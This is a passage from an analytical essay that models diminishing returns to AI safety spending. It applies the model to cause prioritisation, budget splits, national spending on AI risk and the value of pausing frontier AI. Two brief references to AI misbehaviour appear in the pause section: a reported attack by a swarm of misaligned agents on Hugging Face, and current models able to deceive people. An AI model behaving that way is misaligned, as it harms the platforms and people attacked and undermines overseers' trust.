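Published values for philanthropy and AI safety therefore mostly lie between about 0.4 and 1. To see what difference they make, suppose that the next dollar achieves the same amount on every curve, equal to what a k of 1% implies under logarithmic returns. For any η other than 1, the share of the problem solved when resources grow from R0 to R is

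share solved = (k / ln 2) × ((R/R0)^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η).

The table gives the results, with η at 2 included as a steeper case (own calculation).

| η | Solved at 2 times today's budget | Solved at 10 times | Solved at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1.4% | 13% | All of it, at about 70 times |
| 0.375 | 1.3% | 7.4% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 6.2% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 14% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 1.0% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
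| 2 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

A small donor who knows what the next dollar achieves can ignore η. If a field receives $100 million a year, an extra $1 million achieves only 1% less when η is 2 than with linear returns, and an extra $10 million achieves 9% less (own calculation).

For a large funder, η can matter more than k. At 100 times today's budget, lowering η from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the share of the problem solved by about four, as quadrupling k would under logarithmic returns. Lowering η only to 0.7, Cook and Corlouer's value for research, still doubles the share.

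When η is above 1, total progress has a ceiling. With η at 2 and the starting point in the table, no amount of spending could solve more than 1.4% of the problem. Anyone who thinks enough work could remove a tenth of the risk from AI must therefore reject either that value of η or that estimate of the present margin.

The curves separate sooner if k is higher. If k is 10% and every curve starts from the same marginal return, solving the whole problem would take 8 times today's budget under linear returns, 20 times with an η of 0.5, and about 1,000 times under logarithmic returns. With an η of 2, progress would never pass 14% (own calculation).

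### What was the estimate of k about?

The curves in the table all give the same return on the next dollar, but 80,000 Hours' k of 1% was a judgement about a full doubling of the budget. Fitting the curves to that judgement makes them all reach 1% at twice today's budget, and they then give different returns on the next dollar.

The results differ little between curves. In a field with $100 million a year, an extra $1 million would solve 0.010% of the problem under linear returns, 0.012% with η at 0.5, 0.014% under logarithmic returns, and 0.020% with η at 2 (own calculation). The highest figure is twice the lowest, and the guesses about k and the size of the field are uncertain by far more than a factor of two.

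Judgements about much larger increases in resources are less reliable. Kwa tests tractability by asking what humanity could do with 1,000 times the resources. Suppose someone answers that this would solve 10% of a problem that now receives $100 million a year. Working back from that answer to the effect of the next $1 million gives the following results (own calculation).

| η | Share solved by the next $1 million |
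|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 0.0016% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.014% |
| 2 | 0.10% |

The highest figure is now 1,000 times the lowest. Someone estimating the value of a small grant should therefore ask experts about a small increase in resources, even though a thousandfold increase may be easier to picture. Kwa's limits on k also have this weakness, because he assumes logarithmic returns to estimate the effect of a single doubling from that of a thousandfold increase.

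### Comparing causes by what they receive

People often compare causes only by how much money each one gets. By 80,000 Hours' figures, global health receives at least 3,000 times as much as efforts to tackle factory farming. If the two problems are on the same curve, so that an extra dollar would do equal good in each if their budgets were equal, then η determines how much this gap in spending matters (own calculation).

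| η | Advantage of the neglected cause | Points on 80,000 Hours' scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | None | 0 |
| 0.375 | 20 times | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 55 times | 3.5 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 3,000 times | 7.0 |

Under logarithmic returns, neglectedness alone gives a seven-point lead, well above the four points 80,000 Hours wants before it is reasonably confident. The lead would fall below four points if η were 0.5, and would count as a close call if η were 0.375.

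The same correction applies to Todd's comparison of AI work with global health, which relies partly on AI receiving under 1% as much investment. A hundredfold gap in spending contributes a factor of 100 to AI work's advantage under logarithmic returns, but only 10 if η is 0.5 (own calculation). The scale of the risk would then have to account for more of that advantage.

The three-factor formula still holds under other curves. If η is 0.5, k rises with the square root of spending, so k is about 55 times as high for global health as for factory farming. Dividing factory farming's 3,000-fold advantage in neglectedness by 55 gives the correct 55-fold advantage overall. The error comes from assuming k is equal in both fields. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, calls the general version of the framework "ITC", where C stands for crowdedness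 and the share solved per dollar can depend on crowdedness in any way.

### How should a funder divide a budget?

A funder has divided its money best when the last dollar spent on each problem does equal good. Otherwise, it could do more good by moving money from one problem to another. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes this equalising of marginal returns as one of two frameworks that Open Philanthropy uses. The other is importance, neglectedness and tractability, which she treats as a stand-in for cost-effectiveness where direct estimates are too difficult or error-prone.

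For two problems, A and B, with the same η, equal marginal returns mean that

c_A × R_A^(−η) = c_B × R_B^(−η),

where c now includes the scale of each problem. Rearranging gives the rule for dividing the budget:

R_A / R_B = (c_A / c_B)^(1/η).

Under logarithmic returns, c is proportional to scale × k, so each problem's share of the budget should also be proportional to scale × k. For other curves, the funder should make each share proportional to that product raised to the power 1/η, and must estimate k for both problems at the same level of spending.

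In Kwa's example of two causes, A's scale × k is three times B's. The best division between them is as follows (own calculation).

| η | Ratio of A's budget to B's | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | Everything to A | 100% |
| 0.375 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |

The more steeply returns diminish, the stronger the case for spreading money out rather than concentrating it. But using the wrong curve does not always do much harm. A funder that splits its money 75 to 25 loses 2% of the good it could have done if η is really 0.5, and 17% if returns are really linear (own calculation).

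The rule gives the best total funding for each problem, including money from other donors. Suppose other donors already give $300 million to A and $20 million to B, and a new donor has $40 million. A donor who considered only neglectedness would favor B under any of the curves, because it has less funding. Under logarithmic returns, A should get $270 million of the combined $360 million. It already has more than that, so the new donor should give everything to B. If η is 0.5, A should get $324 million, so the donor should give $24 million to A and $16 million to B. If returns are linear, all $40 million should go to A (own calculation).

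Open Philanthropy applied the rule in a worksheet that divides $2.5 billion a year among health and income programmes in poor and rich countries. It set η at 0.5 for health in rich countries and 0.375 for the other three categories. If a healthy year of life is worth as much as a doubling of income, health and income programmes in poor countries get about $1.07 billion each. If the healthy year is worth 2.5 times as much, health programmes there get $2.13 billion and income programmes $185 million, a ratio of 11.5 to 1. Under logarithmic returns the ratio would have been 2.5 to 1. Here too the loss from a mistake is modest, because spending by the first set of values when the second is correct achieves 86% of the possible good.

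### When the causes have different curves

If some causes have flatter curves than others, the best way to divide a budget among them also depends on its size. Suppose a funder with $200 million finds it best to split the money equally between global health programmes with an η of 0.375 and research with logarithmic returns. If its budget grows to $1 billion, it should give about $780 million to global health and $220 million to research. Research then gets more than twice as much money, but its share falls from 50% to 22% (own calculation).

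Open Philanthropy drew the same conclusion in 2021, when its assets were growing, and planned to direct a larger share of its spending to GiveWell's charities. *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years* (Berger and Oehlsen, 2023) explains that Open Philanthropy was reducing this support from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year because its assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021 and it had raised its minimum standard of cost-effectiveness from 1,100–1,200 times its benchmark to just over 2,000 times. If η is 0.375, raising the standard that much removes about 77% of the spending that met the old one, compared with about 43% under logarithmic returns (own calculation).

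Berger and Oehlsen gave a second reason why GiveWell's funding should respond so strongly. GiveWell expected to raise $421 million from other donors in 2024, so even a large change in Open Philanthropy's contribution would change the total only a little. If η is 0.375, raising that contribution from $100 million to $200 million would lower the value of the next dollar by about 6% (own calculation).

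AI safety has had far fewer large donors. Cook and Corlouer assumed that Open Philanthropy had provided two-thirds of all past spending on the problem. If returns are logarithmic, a funder that supplies two-thirds of a field's yearly budget lowers the value of the next dollar by 40% when it doubles its grants, while a donor that supplies 1% of the budget lowers it by only 1% (own calculation).

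## What does the curve imply for large safety budgets and for a pause?

A government deciding whether to spend 1% of national income on AI safety has to consider the shape of the returns curve, as do companies deciding whether to slow down for two years, but a donor choosing the next grant can ignore it. Economists and philosophers who model large changes have to choose a curve, and not all of their models use the logarithmic one.

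### Spending a share of national income

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The economist Charles Jones used this comparison to ask what a similar or larger risk from AI would justify. In the model that Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, builds, people can spend part of their income on safety for ten years and then face a single risk of extinction. If each of N people spends x, that risk is

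δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × e^(−αNx).

Here δ0 is the risk with no spending (1% in the baseline), φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove (half in the baseline), and α is the effectiveness of spending. Jones sets α so that spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. Spending a second year's GDP would remove half of the remaining removable risk.

To measure benefits, Jones values a life at about $10 million, a standard US government figure that is 180 times average yearly consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, and then varies the inputs one at a time.

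| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
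| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Raising the highest possible risk from 2% to 10% increased the average to 20.7%.

These percentages look too high, apparently because the model compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $23,000 per person at Jones's value of life, after his adjustments for age and discounting. Spending 15.8% of average consumption for ten years costs about $88,000 (own calculation). In the introduction, Jones spreads the willingness to pay over the years until the danger arrives, but the formula behind the 15.8% does not.

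If the model counts all ten years of costs, optimal spending in the baseline falls to zero. It rises to 2.7% of GDP if the model also counts one future generation, and to 15.8% if the risk is 10% instead of 1% (own calculation). People who accept the higher risk estimates therefore still have a case for very large budgets. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, without any special concern for the distant future, justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

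Jones varied the numbers in the formula but not its shape, which matters just as much. If AI safety spending is $600 million a year, as the broad count of 3,000 people implied, it is about 0.002% of US GDP. The next table gives k at different budgets on Jones's baseline curve (own calculation).

| Increase in yearly spending, share of GDP | Share of the total risk removed |
|---|---|
| 0.002% to 0.004% | 0.007% |
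| 1% to 2% | 3.1% |
| 5% to 10% | 10.4% |
| 10% to 20% | 12.5% |
| 20% to 40% | 9.4% |

Returns on this curve are almost linear at first, so k at today's budget is about 1/140 of the 1% that 80,000 Hours used. Under logarithmic returns, the first increases in spending achieve much more and the later ones much less. These are the results for the best yearly spending if we keep Jones's value of life, count all ten years of costs and change only the curve (own calculation).

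| Risk over the decade | Jones's curve | Logarithmic, k = 1% | Logarithmic, k = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Nothing | 0.18% of GDP | 1.7% of GDP |
| 10% | 15.8% of GDP | 1.7% of GDP | 2.1% of GDP |

Even the smallest logarithmic figure, 0.18% of GDP, is about 85 times the present budget, so someone who accepts a k of only 1% and a risk of only 1% should still want much more spending. At a risk of 10%, however, the logarithmic curve with k at 1% supports about a ninth of the budget that Jones's curve does, and this smaller budget would remove only a tenth of the risk. With k at 10%, spending stops at 2.1% of GDP because that is enough to solve the whole problem.

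### Can growth itself reduce the risk?

A pause changes how long people live with dangerous technology as well as how much research they do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models in which halting technological development is perfectly safe. If a risky technology already exists, further development can bring forward a technical solution and make society richer, and so more willing to pay for safety. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high.

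Suppose a technology carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year until a later invention makes it safe. The total risk is 4.9% if that invention takes 50 years, and 2.5% if growth is twice as fast and the invention takes 25 years (own calculation). A pause that delayed the invention would increase the total risk.

The outcome depends partly on the returns to safety research. In the model's first version, from 2020, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable in the long run if returns to research diminish rapidly and economic growth greatly increases the risk. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the early work, one commenter also doubted that wealth would make people careful, since even rich countries may build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered.

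The case for faster growth applies less clearly to a pause in AI alone. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a "sector-neutral acceleration", in which technology advances faster in all sectors. Slowing the development of more capable AI while safety research continues differs from a sector-neutral slowdown because it could delay the new danger without delaying the remedy. It would still prolong any risks that more advanced AI would have helped to remove.

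### How long is it worth waiting?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching now would increase their life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97%.

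When waiting is also an option, the risk of a launch at time t is

P(t) = p0 × e^(−rt),

where p0 is the risk today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. Waiting lowers this risk, but people die in the meantime. With m0 as the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m1 as the rate after it (1/1,400), the delay that maximises life expectancy is

best delay = (1/r) × ln(p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)),

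or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It produces the following delays (own calculation).

| Risk today | Safety work cuts risk by 5% a year | By 20% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 1 month | 1.6 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 95% | 21 years | 10 years | 5 years |

The longest delays are warranted when the initial risk is high and safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. Very slow progress gives little reason to wait, while very fast progress soon makes further delay unnecessary.

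If k is the share of the remaining problem that each doubling of safety research solves, and the stock of research grows at a steady rate, risk falls by a constant percentage each year. With growth of 25% a year, continuously compounded, the stock doubles every 2.8 years. Risk then falls by about 0.4% a year if k is 1%, and by 3.7% if k is 10%. Under Bostrom's formula, waiting is worthwhile only if today's risk exceeds 85% in the first case and 39% in the second. A risk of 10% would justify a delay only if k were at least about 45% (own calculation).

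Bostrom's other checks move the best launch date in both directions. Caring less about the distant future usually favours a later launch, because the extra centuries of life count for less. Aversion to gambling with one's life also favours delay. An earlier launch becomes more attractive if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer. Waiting would do less harm if ordinary death rates fell sharply, and more if the world were more dangerous. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

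The choice to count only existing people matters most. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) instead weighs the risk of launching AI against the other risks that build up while humanity waits. The best time to launch is when further safety work no longer raises the chance of survival faster than those other risks lower it. With a 10% risk from AI and research growing at 25% a year, waiting another year improves the chance of survival if other extinction risks are below about 0.04% a year when k is 1%, or 0.4% a year when k is 10% (own calculation). Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival could therefore want a long delay at values of k that give the existing people Bostrom counts no reason to wait.

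### What would an extra year or two add?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. His plan, which would not halt all training, starts with independent evaluators working inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then a global agreement. He believed that gaining "even an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

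Under logarithmic returns, the value of the extra time depends on how much it adds to the stock of safety research. Suppose the stock has long grown at 25% a year, continuously compounded. After n extra years at that rate,

extra doublings = 0.25 × n / ln 2.

Two years add 0.72 of a doubling. If the yearly flow of research stops growing when the pause begins, each year adds a quarter of the initial stock, so two years add log2(1.5), or 0.58 of a doubling. The extra time then removes 0.6–0.7% of the risk if k is 1%, and 6–7% if k is 10%. A 10% risk would fall to about 9.9% with the lower k and about 9.3% with the higher (own calculation).

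Amodei did not quantify "greatly reduce". Halving the risk in two years would require a k of about 69%, and no value of k would halve it in one year (own calculation). He must therefore expect k to be much higher than most of the estimates so far, or expect the extra time to do more than add to the existing stock of research.

In his follow-up essay, published on 30 November 2026, he made the proposal more concrete by suggesting a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic committed to trying a 14-day version. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, modelled both in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He estimated that the longer wait would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and that the 14-day wait would delay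 it by about four weeks if Anthropic kept to the policy throughout the period of rapid progress. The table converts these delays, and some longer ones, into doublings (own calculation). The lower figures assume that the flow of research stops growing, and the higher figures assume that it continues to grow.

| Delay | Extra doublings | Risk removed if k = 1% | Risk removed if k = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
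| 4 weeks | 0.03 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 5 months | 0.14–0.15 | 0.14–0.15% | 1.4–1.5% |
| 1 year | 0.32–0.36 | 0.3–0.4% | 3–4% |
| 2 years | 0.58–0.72 | 0.6–0.7% | 6–7% |
| 10 years | 1.8–3.6 | 2–4% | 18–36% |

The value of a pause depends on how long it delays dangerous AI, which may be much less than the length of the pause. Lifland estimated that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

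Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that this probably requires international cooperation because the US lead over China is much shorter. Logarithmic returns are at least as discouraging. With k at 10%, reducing a risk from 10% to 1% takes nine doublings, or 25 years of research growing at 25% a year (own calculation). The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's original plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the 14-day offer, he changed the 50 to 85 (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

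### Research that needs time or newer models

The conversion into doublings treats extra time as interchangeable with extra effort. If the danger is two years away, a two-year pause adds as much research as raising effort to about 2.6 times the planned level for the next two years. That would require about 8,000 people instead of 3,000 (own calculation), all immediately productive. The comparison undervalues a pause if some research cannot go faster with more staff, such as a series of experiments that each depend on the last.

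But slow research may need much more than two years. Karnofsky (2024) warned in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* that a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades. He recommended that companies adopt rough safety practices early and revise them as problems appear. A slowdown would give companies time for more revisions, but they would learn less from experience if it kept new models out of use.

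Amodei mainly argues that current models have made safety research more productive. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

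If he is right, much of the older research may not belong in the stock. Suppose only the past year's work, on models similar to today's, is relevant. Two more years at the same pace would triple that stock, which is 1.6 doublings instead of 0.58, and would remove 16% of the risk at a k of 10% (own calculation). But that k was chosen for doubling the whole field, and may not apply to this newer kind of research.

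The same reasoning can favour pausing later. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work. In his more detailed model, safety improves very quickly for weeks or months, more slowly for about a year, and eventually hardly at all. The best policy in that model is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. Suppose the risk is 10%, and a year's research cuts it by a twentieth before developers have such a system and by half afterwards. A one-year pause would then leave a risk of 9.5% if taken before that point and 5% if taken after it (own calculation).

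Tests during the late pause would also help developers decide when to launch. Bostrom models a developer who starts with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. The developer launches sooner if the system passes repeated tests and later if it keeps failing. The tests have value even when no further research reduces the risk, but only if a failed test can stop a launch.

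Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Bostrom worries that an early pause might seem pointless and leave people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. A late pause also has a weakness, since competition may be fiercest when a company believes it is months from AGI.

### Rivals who keep going

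A company that pauses alone gains time only until a competitor catches up. Bostrom judges that the leading developers are at most a few months apart. If a competitor reaches dangerous capabilities on the original date, the leader's two-year pause adds nothing to the research done before that date.

A pause could also make the outcome worse. Suppose the risk is 10% if the present leader builds dangerous AI first and 20% if a less careful rival does. With k at 10%, a two-year pause lowers the leader's risk to 9.3%, but it increases the overall risk if it has more than about a 7% chance of giving the rival the lead. With k at 1%, that threshold falls to 0.7% (own calculation). A low k therefore does much more to weaken the case for a pause that others might not join than the case for a universal one.

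Amodei's plan tries to address this problem. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and supports tighter chip controls and better protection against model theft. The first responses from governments were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

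Even a universal pause on training large models might not stop progress in chips and algorithms. Bostrom warns that AI could then advance explosively when the pause ends. If developers made up half of a two-year delay, the net gain would be one year, or about a third of a doubling (own calculation).

### What else happens during a pause

Some benefits of a pause do not depend on new discoveries. Amodei wants time for public debate and for companies to improve what he calls operational excellence, which includes applying precautions they already understand. If much of the risk comes from carelessness, a few months of better practice could reduce it more than the calculation for research suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.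 A pause could also give governments time to negotiate and pass laws. Bostrom accepts that calls for a pause might increase safety funding even if the pause never happens.

Bostrom lists more possible harms from a pause. One that exempts national security could move AI development into military programmes with less oversight. Enforcing a global ban might require a dangerous amount of central control, and a temporary halt could become permanent.

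If advanced AI would cure most diseases, delaying it would also mean more deaths from disease. About 170,000 people die every day, or 124 million over two years. With k at 10% and a 10% risk of extinction, two extra years of research would save about 58 million of the people alive today in expectation. With k at 1%, the figure is about 6 million (own calculation). If a successful launch would prevent most of those 124 million deaths, the research alone would not justify the pause for people alive today at either value of k. The pause could still be justified if we count future generations or expect it to have large benefits besides research.
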